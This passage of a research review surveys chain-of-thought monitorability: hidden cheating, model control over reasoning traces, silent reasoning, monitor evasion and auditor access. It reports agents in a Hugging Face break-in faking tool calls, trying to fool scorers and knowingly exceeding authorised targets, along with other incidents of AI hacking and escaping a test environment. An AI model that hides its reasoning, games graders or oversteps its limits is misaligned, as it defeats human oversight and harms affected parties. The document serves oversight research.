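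The same applies to odd vocabulary. Suppose a model wrote "parser too hard, 太难, hardcode expected output, overshadow overshadow". The line mixes languages and includes nonsense, but a monitor could still recognise the cheat from "hardcode expected output". If the model wrote "apply the usual vantage" instead, a monitor could recognise the cheat only after learning what "vantage" meant in that model's traces. If the meaning kept shifting during training, the monitor would have to keep relearning it.

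A tidy trace misleads a monitor when evidence of cheating is missing from it and nothing looks wrong. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which graders could see the trace. Over the run, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

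Suppose a developer's model cheated in 100 of 1,000 attempts at the start, and that actual cheating then rose in proportion to the signs of it.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with cheating | 100 | 126 |
| Cheating mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Cheating not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Cheating would have risen by a quarter and unmentioned cheating would have quadrupled, but a developer who relied on the traces would see cheating fall by about a tenth. In a comparable run where graders couldn't see the trace, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, so direct pressure on the trace is the likely cause of the rise in unmentioned cheating. But that pressure was at least partly on the trace's content, so the result doesn't show that rewarding plain English would have the same effect.

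How much a misleading trace matters depends on what else the monitor can see. If a model deletes a test file, the deletion is in the log whatever the trace contains. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer to a hard question, the answer looks like an honest mistake, and only the reasoning could show otherwise. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a *Science News* article, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, as in the second example.

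### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information there.

The reported controllability score rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The best model in OpenAI's tests that March had scored 15.4%. But Astra isn't the only model with high controllability. According to Cheng, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still controlled its trace better than any current model in October. Nobody had noticed because the tests didn't exist when that model came out.

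OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Summing up this result, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer but harder to monitor.

These two changes are hard to separate, because flags can fall through better behaviour or worse detection. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, worse detection alone would halve the number of flags. Detection probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since programming leaves plenty of visible actions and OpenAI's other tests also suggest better behaviour. But the flag count would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI also published how well the monitor detected known misbehaviour by each model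 in those tasks.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers saw Astra reasoning less in visible text. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to disclose such changes.

The system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated. Recent frontier models can sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests, and in some of these tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

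A model that is aware of being tested might write more openly or more carefully, which makes every result in this area harder to interpret. Researchers often detect this awareness by reading the trace, so they may miss it if models write less.

### Recurrent depth

Part of the alarm about Astra concerned its architecture. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch story, based on reporting by The Information, that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. Researchers also call such a model a looped transformer.

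An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once to produce the next token. With recurrent depth, the model can send the result back through some or all of those layers, once or several times, before producing a token. A 50-layer model that runs all its layers eight times can do up to 400 layers of sequential computation per token. An ordinary 50-layer model would have to write several tokens, feeding each back in, to do as much.

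A loop gives the result of a late layer another way back to an early one, and nothing that passes through the loop appears as text. This weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the written trace.

The argument still holds because the number of loops is limited. A problem that needs 100,000 layers of sequential work won't fit into 400. But looping lets the model do more sequential work before it has to write, and a monitor sees none of the reasoning on problems the model can solve without writing. Looping hides this reasoning even when there is no pressure on the trace and the model has no tendency to deceive.

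OpenAI attributes Astra's fall in monitorability to a general increase in capability, and denies that recurrent depth or direct pressure on the trace caused it. Outsiders can't check this without a version of Astra that lacks the recurrent loops. Even that comparison could mislead, because if loops make a model better at predicting text, and better prediction makes it better at unwritten reasoning, some of the effect of the architecture will look like an effect of capability.

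### Unreadable, controllable and missing text

Reports about Astra often run together several different problems. They call for different remedies, and only one of them is really about legibility.

| Problem | What the monitor receives | Would a better reader help? | Evidence from Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | The evidence, in words it can't interpret | Yes, if it can learn the words | OpenAI does not list this as a cause |
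| Controllable text | Whatever the model includes when told what to leave out | Only if traces of the evidence remain | A large rise in control |
| Missing text | Little or nothing about some steps | No | More reasoning without written steps |

Controllable text can still be informative. A model that can write its whole trace in capital letters has good control, but a monitor can still read the trace. The worrying skill is leaving out a specific piece of information while still using it. A single controllability score combines both skills, so the jump to 60.9% doesn't mean that Astra can hide any given piece of information 60.9% of the time.

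A model can leave out information it uses mainly by doing the relevant step internally or by writing the step in disguised form. OpenAI has seen no evidence of disguised steps in Astra's traces, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If that is right, a model's control over its trace is dangerous mainly when the model can do a step internally and leave it out of the text.

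The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

That is a large jump, but the minutes measure how hard the problems are for people. They don't show that Astra could silently plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage, which would involve unfamiliar software, missing information and the need to react to events. Mathematics problems are self-contained, and models have had a lot of practice at them.

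AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This fits OpenAI's view that long tasks remain safer. The result applies only to models following explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

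### Four causes that aren't form constraints

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated training data. It measured monitorability indirectly, through how well models reason without a trace and how well they control the trace when they write one.

| Factor | Effect OpenAI found |
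|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | More ability without a trace |
| Some changes in architecture | More ability without a trace |
| RL | Can increase control over the trace |
| Model-generated data | Can increase control over the trace |

The first result uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers have spent years trying to reduce it. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens.

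It makes sense that lower perplexity goes with more silent reasoning, because web pages often give a result without the working. To predict the number after "17 × 24 =", a model has to compute it in a single pass through its layers. Training rewards the model for learning such computations, so a better base model will tend to have learned more of them before anyone teaches it to write a trace.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same relationship and finds a strong correlation. The post asks all leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a trace, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models can't fully separate perplexity from everything else that improves between generations, such as size and data. Still, the proposed mechanism is simple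 enough that the link is probably at least partly causal.

In OpenAI's March study, control fell during RL, so the effect of RL seems to depend on the model and the training. OpenAI's data may also contain more examples of models following instructions about their own reasoning, or more text about how developers monitor traces. Either could plausibly teach a later model to control what it writes, but neither has been shown to be a cause.

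OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, but warns that its two measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out every step because it learned to reason that way, and a model with excellent control over its trace may never use it to hide anything. The study is therefore better evidence of what future models could leave out of their traces than of what they will leave out.

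### AISI's December report

AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might deteriorate. AISI then tracked the relevant properties when it tested new models before release.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

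AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly than studies that focus on traces do, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other available evidence. By that definition, a model with an empty trace can still be monitorable if its actions show what it is doing. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

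### How much of the decline is about form?

Messy text seems to account for very little of the decline in 2026. In its account of Astra, OpenAI mentions control and omission, but not strange vocabulary or mixed languages. AISI's most striking result comes from problems where the model wrote no working. The best-documented cases of very strange traces come from o3, a 2025 model, and OpenAI still found most models fairly easy to monitor in its tests that year.

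The rest is harder to divide between controllable and missing text, because leaving out a step becomes a serious threat only once a model can do that step silently. The jump from 6 to 40 minutes suggests silent ability is the more basic change. Silent ability also affects ordinary use, whereas the evidence on control comes mostly from models following instructions.

Form may still matter for two reasons. First, semantic drift is hard to detect, so a monitor could be missing evidence in words that everyone assumes they understand. Second, form constraints could in principle have helped move reasoning out of the text. OpenAI says it applied no direct pressure to Astra's trace, which makes this less likely for Astra, but training on answers can still affect the trace indirectly.

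A developer could measure how many of a monitor's failures come from unreadable text and how many from missing evidence by studying cases where it already knows that the model misbehaved and the monitor missed it. People would read those traces with plenty of time and a glossary built from the model's other traces. If they found the evidence in 3 of 40 missed cases, unreadable text would account for 7.5% of the failures. The developer could then rerun the tasks from the other 37 without any instruction or incentive to hide the behaviour. If the evidence appeared this time, the model had probably kept it out of the original trace, and if it didn't, the model probably never needed to write the reasoning down.

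## What can users and outside auditors learn from a trace?

A developer's own researchers can read the raw trace and look up how training shaped it. Users and outside auditors usually have less information, and what they can learn depends first on what the developer gives them.

### Who sees what

| Reader | Usual access | Knowledge of how the trace was trained |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone running an open-weight model | The raw trace and the model itself | Whatever the developer published |
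| User of a leading closed model | A summary | Whatever the developer published |
| Selected evaluator | Raw traces from some developers, summaries from others | The developer's assurances |
| Invited incident investigator | Raw traces from the incident | Whatever the developer agrees to share |

Users and auditors can learn more from a trace if they can also run the model. With an open-weight model, they can edit the trace or cut it short, then have the model answer again from there. Researchers use this method to test whether an answer depends on the reasoning.

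*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) complained that users of o3 tended to see only a sanitised summary. Evaluators sometimes get more. For one study, METR had raw traces of GPT-5 from OpenAI, but only summarised traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR has since evaluated newer models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but such partnerships don't necessarily include access to raw traces.

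Access also comes with conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In the GPT-5 study, OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI models to monitor transcripts that included the raw trace. This ruled out monitoring those transcripts with another company's model, which might catch problems that OpenAI's models all miss.

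### What a summary removes

Emmons and colleagues measure both legibility and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A summary normally raises legibility and lowers coverage.

Suppose a raw trace reads "parser too hard, vantage only checks output?, hardcode it", and the summary reads "I looked at how the tests work and chose an approach that passes them." The summary is easy to follow and contains nothing false, but it omits the decision to hardcode because the parser was too hard. It also omits the odd word "vantage", which might have meant the grader. The summariser had to interpret that word, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the trace was ambiguous.

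A summary also depends on two models, the one that reasons and the one that summarises. Suppose a model cheats in 100 attempts and mentions it in 80 of the raw traces, and the summariser keeps 60 of those mentions. Even if a separate test reveals all 100 cases, an auditor who sees only the summaries can't tell how many of the 40 missing mentions the reasoning model left out and how many the summariser dropped.

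METR's study gives some idea of how useful raw traces are. An agent had a main task, such as finding how many votes were cast in an Austrian election, and a secret side task, such as copying a phrase into a file. A monitor had access to the main task and the agent's work, but not to the side task's instructions. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger it.

When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without its trace and 80% with it. The share that escaped therefore fell from 48% to 20%. (METR's opening summary puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, but these figures give 28. The larger number may be the relative increase, which is 54%.)

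Summarised traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped the monitors less. METR suggests that the summaries may be part of the reason, but the monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing any reasoning, so there was less room to improve. The runs METR could include also differed between the two models. There were only six main tasks and nine side tasks, so this is weak evidence about summaries. A developer could get much better evidence by testing the same monitor on the same runs with the raw trace, with the summary and with no trace.

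A summary is still useful to ordinary users because it can show that the model misread the question or relied on the wrong document. But DeepSeek's warning about misplaced trust applies even more to summaries, because a second model has made the reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

### Testing, watching and reconstructing

Auditors test models before release, monitors watch them in operation, and investigators reconstruct incidents. A defect in a trace can be trivial for one of these jobs and serious for another.

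| | Odd or shifting wording | Mixed languages | Missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Testers may not know whether the model recognised the test | Searches for English words miss some passages | Good behaviour and silent awareness of the test can look the same |
| Watching in operation | The monitor must decide before anyone has worked out the term | Little harm if the monitor reads both languages | The monitor has only actions and outputs |
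| Reconstructing an incident | Slow work, with a risk of early misreadings | Translation is usually possible | Motives may be lost for good |

In testing, the trace matters most when the model does nothing wrong, since testers need to know why it behaved well. A model may decline to cheat because it objects to cheating or because it suspects a test. Often only a single remark in the trace reveals the reason, and testers can miss it if the model uses even one word with a private meaning.

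While a model is operating, the advantage of a trace is that someone who sees a worrying intention in it can step in before the model acts on it, as Delaney, Guest and Araujo point out in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. This works only if the monitor understands the intention straight away. A term that takes a researcher an afternoon to decipher is close to useless to a monitor who has only a few seconds, although the researcher can add it to a glossary for next time.

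Investigators have more time and need different information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats traces as a way to identify causes, which often can't be determined from a log of actions alone. If an agent deletes a folder, the log may be equally consistent with a misread instruction, a mistaken file name and sabotage.

### Reading the Hugging Face traces

The largest published attempt at this kind of reconstruction followed an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with one another and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research study the evidence on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from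 about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The traces revealed a lot about the agents' motives. A classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour showed an interest in the program that would score their tasks. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents hoped to learn how to fool the scorer. The classifier also found 89 interested in solutions or other agents' records, so the motives overlapped. An auditor with only a log of the break-in would probably have thought that the agents simply wanted to steal answers.

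The traces also showed that agents understood the limits they were breaking. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," so that agent, at least, had not misread its instructions.

Much of the wording was hard to interpret, even though it was mostly English. Agents called themselves "poisoned" after seeing an answer in a way they thought would disqualify them, and called the scorer "causal" because they believed it checked how they had found the answer. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had far more transcripts. In another passage, they believed "oracle" referred to the information an experiment would produce, but they weren't certain.

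They dealt with this mainly by adding context. They traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them, and used the larger dataset to check that a name usually belonged to one agent. When they still couldn't interpret a passage they were paraphrasing, they put their guess in angle brackets. The same marking would be useful in summaries for users, because it shows readers which parts are interpretation. Context helps much less with the stranger text METR had seen earlier from GPT-5, such as "Ear illusions".

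The amount of text was as big an obstacle as the wording. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and many of the transcripts ran to several million. Wijk and colleagues therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't state explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on Sol, and Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if Sol had lied to them.

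System resets had removed parts of many transcripts, although Wijk and colleagues think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They also couldn't rerun the main model involved to test their explanations, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

Readers of the published report see even less of the traces. The private version contained more than 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that wanting to keep developers willing to invite outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

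### Why an auditor needs the training history

The incident allowed an unusual comparison between reasoning traces and records of actions. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents faked tool calls, so the recorded command or output wasn't the real one. The cases investigators found were small tests. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Yet they showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, and in one trace the agent openly discussed a fake that had just worked.

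Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, so the agents had learned to write them without regard to whether a scorer would read them. If so, the traces were useful evidence because of how OpenAI trained the model. An auditor should put less trust in equally frank-looking traces from a model that was graded on its traces.

The small Google training run in which graders could see the trace shows how much this can matter. The table takes the share of cheating that went unmentioned at the start and at the end of that run, and applies each to a hypothetical model that cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts and never mentions cheating in the other 900.

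| Share of cheating left unmentioned | Clean traces | Clean traces that hide cheating | Chance that a clean trace hides cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 911 | 11 | 1.2% |
| 36.4% | 936 | 36 | 3.9% |

The second model's traces look slightly better because more of them are clean, but each clean trace is about three times as likely to hide cheating. An auditor can't tell from a single trace which row applies.

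The auditor therefore needs to know whether graders had access to the trace, where the example traces came from, how the developer filtered them, and whether training put pressure on length or language. Pressure on language matters less for this calculation, but it affects what an auditor can infer from readable text. If a model was rewarded for English, its English traces don't show that its language would have stayed stable without the reward.

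Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for this. METR says that many of the checks in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment relied on specific assurances from OpenAI. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI redacted some context about how the main model was trained. Developers can also be wrong, as Anthropic's repeated revisions to its exposure figures show. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends that assessors consider whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. To answer that, an assessor would need the reward code and samples of what graders received, as well as the traces.

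### AISI's May 2026 report

For its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, AISI asked experts how evidence of this kind could degrade. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine five sources of evidence: behaviour, reasoning traces, internal activations, the way a system stores memories, and training for honesty. AISI identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could get worse. It considers present methods largely effective, but dependent on features of today's models that developers may not keep.

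Models that recognise tests and change their behaviour mainly undermine testing before release, while architectures that reason in hidden internal states would undermine monitoring in operation. The experts disagreed about whether such architectures would become dominant, and about whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm without readable reasoning. In a summary of the report, Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor, because it works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating but isn't sufficient by itself.

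Changes in agents' memory would affect investigators most, because today's agents store notes and communicate in text. If the agents in the Hugging Face incident had exchanged vectors (lists of numbers with no fixed meaning in any human language), investigators would not have had the 70,000 messages to read.

AISI's main advice on preserving this evidence is to keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training, so that they can serve as independent checks. These sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training. A developer that trains against one trace monitor and keeps a similar one for evaluation gains little, because a model that learns to satisfy the first will probably satisfy the second.

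The report also recommends keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and storing enough logs to reproduce worrying behaviour. Developers should state which properties their safety arguments depend on and forecast how long those properties will last. Otherwise an argument that relies on readable traces can stop being valid without anyone noticing. Much of this costs little compared with training a frontier model, but keeping reasoning in text could mean giving up a more capable architecture, which is much harder to ask of a company racing its competitors.

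### What developers have to disclose

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to create standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful traces are, and to report the results in model cards "as appropriate", so its members can comply without publishing any traces. OpenAI has made one specific commitment, which is to track CoT controllability in its models from GPT-5.4 on, according to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues. Outsiders learned of the jump in GPT-6 Astra's controllability through this tracking.

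In the EU, this kind of reporting is more formal. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Constantin reports that the code turns the 2025 position paper's request that developers evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The code's safety chapter, as published in July 2025, has developers include in their model reports information relevant to whether safety measures still work, for example that a model's chain of thought has become less legible to humans.

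This duty is useful but limited. Without a common measure of legibility, two developers could describe the same change very differently. The example also doesn't clearly cover a model whose traces stay readable but contain less of its reasoning, which was the main change in 2026. A filing to the AI Office informs the regulator but not users or independent auditors.

Duties to report incidents are separate. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office and the public. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI finds it far from clear that the breach triggered any of those laws.

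### The case for accountability

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't gain capability at the expense of scrutability. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents from 2026. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

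Readable traces can help a court or regulator decide who is responsible when an agent causes damage, because legal responsibility often depends on what someone knew, intended or could have foreseen. If the damage happened because the agent's instructions were ambiguous, the person who wrote them may be at fault. If the trace shows that the agent understood the limits and ignored them, the court or regulator would look more closely at how the developer trained and supervised it. If earlier traces contained similar plans, the developer may have had a warning. Without readable traces, a developer could call almost any incident an honest misunderstanding, and outsiders would find it hard to show otherwise.

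A trace can be unfaithful, so it is evidence about a model's reasoning but not proof of it. Strict liability, under which a company pays for damage whatever the cause, would require much less of this evidence, though investigators would still want to know the cause to prevent a repeat. Still, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that agents' logs and traces can make their work more auditable than equivalent human work, an advantage that seems worth keeping.

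Developers withhold raw traces mostly because publishing them could help competitors and tempt developers to sanitise what the public will read. Giving auditors confidential access avoids most of these problems, but the auditors may then depend on the developer for permission to publish and for future invitations.

A company that expects its traces to be used as evidence in court may be similarly tempted to tidy them or delete them early. Rules on keeping evidence could at least prevent deletion, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that the US state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep. For an incident like the one in July, developers would need to keep at least the raw traces, the logs of actions, a copy of the model, and a record of any training that acted on its traces.

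## Can a trace be made more informative without training it to look good?

Access to the raw trace doesn't help an auditor if the trace leaves out what the auditor needs to know. Rewarding traces that read well won't fix this, because a model can earn that reward without revealing anything more. Researchers have therefore tried methods meant to increase how much a reader can check or learn from the trace.

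### Prover-verifier games

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family and worked on school mathematics. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. Training alternated between two phases:

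1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds of the prover.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, RL rewarded right solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it rewarded wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

Without the sneaky role, the prover might simply learn tricks that make any solution convincing. Unlike a reward for tidy prose, this role supplies deceptive solutions each round that help train the next verifier, so the prover has to find a kind of clarity that is hard to imitate in a wrong solution.

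Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only right answers, the solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, and contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over successive rounds of the game, contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were right much more often than the original model's and about as easy to check, so the game preserved clarity as the model improved but did not increase it beyond its starting level.

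*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The method also needs problems with known answers and a verifier of suitable size. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

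This experiment trained visible solutions, which served as both the model's working and its explanation. Reasoning models have since separated the two, so the result doesn't show how the game would affect a hidden trace. Kirchner and colleagues thought that using the same text for both might have caused the loss of accuracy, and warned that pressure on the working could lead a model to hide its intentions. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its working into a clear proof.

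### Separate models for thinking and presenting

Kim and Lee tested that idea on similar problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter "solver" only to get right answers, then froze it and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. On 1,024 new problems, the solver's accuracy was 57.0%, and the accuracy of the translated solutions was 56.9%. A single model that played the ordinary game got only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that it may have scored lower because it had to write its proof without reasoning first.

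They did not test the translations on people, so the only evidence that the translations are easier to read comes from looking at samples. They call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, as 99.8% did. The translator could replace the solver's reasoning with a neater argument and still meet that standard. That replacement would be fine for a reader who wants to check the answer, but not for one who wants to know how the solver reached it.

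Freezing the solver also protects its working from spillover, because the verifier's scores train only the translator.

### Translating a trace afterwards

A developer can also translate raw traces after the model has written them, without training that model. A translation meant for a monitor should keep the doubts, false starts and admissions that summaries tend to lose. The translator could use a glossary built from the model's other traces. It could also mark its guesses, as the Hugging Face investigators did with angle brackets.

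Translation can't recover a step that the model never wrote, and the main danger is that the translator adds a motive that isn't in the trace. A developer who already knows which attempts involved cheating can test for this by giving a monitor both the raw and the translated traces. If the monitor catches more cheating in the translated traces without flagging more honest attempts, the original wording was probably making the cheating hard to detect. If it also flags many more honest attempts, the translator is probably adding meaning that isn't there.

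### Filtering and rewriting traces for the next model

A developer can change what future traces contain by editing the examples before a new model imitates them. DeepSeek rewrote R1-Zero's traces mainly for style, but a developer could use the same process to make traces more informative. The developer could drop traces whose steps make no difference to the answer, and rewrite the rest to replace private vocabulary while keeping doubts and failed attempts.

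A model has far fewer chances to exploit mistakes in a filter or rewriter than mistakes in a reward. But if a filter removes admissions of cheating, the next model can still learn to leave them out of its traces.

Anthropic's test with paraphrased mathematics traces suggests that rewording alone does little harm. But a rewriter can shorten the reasoning despite instructions to preserve it, as GPT-5.5 often did.

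A rewriter that is given the right answer might also write a clean argument that the original model never used. A model trained on such rewrites would then learn to justify answers after the fact. To check for this, researchers have to cut or edit the rewritten steps and see whether the answer changes, which takes much more work than checking for odd words.

### Rewarding information about the output

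Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding a trace for how well it predicts the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, a trace Z and an output O,

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows only the prompt, and the second is what remains after they read the trace.

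Suppose a model hard-codes the expected test results in half of its attempts at a programming task and writes a real solution in the other half. If its traces mention hard-coding equally often in both cases, they don't help predict which it will do, and the mutual information is zero. If they mention it exactly when the model goes on to do it, the mutual information is one bit.

The reward follows from this definition in four steps.

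1. Mutual information equals the average of log P(o | x, z) − log P(o | x), which is how much more probable the trace makes the output. The value for one attempt can therefore serve as that attempt's reward.
2. The model itself supplies P(o | x, z), because it gives a probability to every token it might write. Calculating P(o | x) exactly would require every possible trace, so Anwar and colleagues use the average over the n traces sampled for that prompt.
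3. They divide by the length of the output, |o|. The reward for attempt i is then

   r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))]

4. They cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile. The most informative traces gain nothing by improving further, so training concentrates on the rest.

For example, take a group of four attempts, and ignore the length of the output. Two traces contain a plan to hard-code the results and two a plan for a general solution. The model gives a particular hard-coded program a probability of 0.9 after either of the first two traces and 0.1 after either of the others, an average of 0.5. (Real programs have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratio matters.)

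| Trace before the hard-coded program | Probability after this trace | Average over all four | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to hard-code | 0.9 | 0.5 | log₂ 1.8 = +0.85 |
| Plans a general solution | 0.1 | 0.5 | log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 |

The reward favours the trace that describes what the program does, even though the program cheats.

High mutual information doesn't guarantee that words have their usual meanings. If the model planned a general solution whenever it was about to hard-code, and planned to hard-code whenever it was about to write a real solution, the mutual information would still be one bit. Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given trace. They measure the change with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

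χ² = Σ (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

If a trace led to hard-coding 90% of the time before training and 10% afterwards, its divergence would be 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1, or about 7.1. The average budgets in the experiments range from 0.2 to 1, so inventing a new code that changed a trace's meaning this much would use at least seven times the average budget. The information reward changes how the model writes traces, while the constraint applies only to output tokens.

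An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), used RL with rewards for mutual information, doing the task, and satisfying a monitor. It treats mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. The new method drops the last two rewards and adds a separate training stage.

### Results on three degraded models

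Anwar and colleagues tested this on three models whose traces had become less useful. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to produce shorter traces. They used science questions from GPQA for the new training, then measured how much of the lost monitorability it recovered and how much of the reduction in length it kept.

| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Saving in length kept |
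|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The training also recovered some accuracy. On AIME, compression had lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the training raised it to 64.2%. However, simply rewarding longer traces recovered monitorability about as well, so this test is weak evidence for mutual information in particular.

The raw grades also differ between parts of the paper. One table gives the recovered model 3.465 on GPQA, below the 3.480 reported elsewhere for the compressed model it started from. Comparisons within one evaluation are safer, and three different graders each found a gain of about 0.18 or 0.19 in such comparisons.

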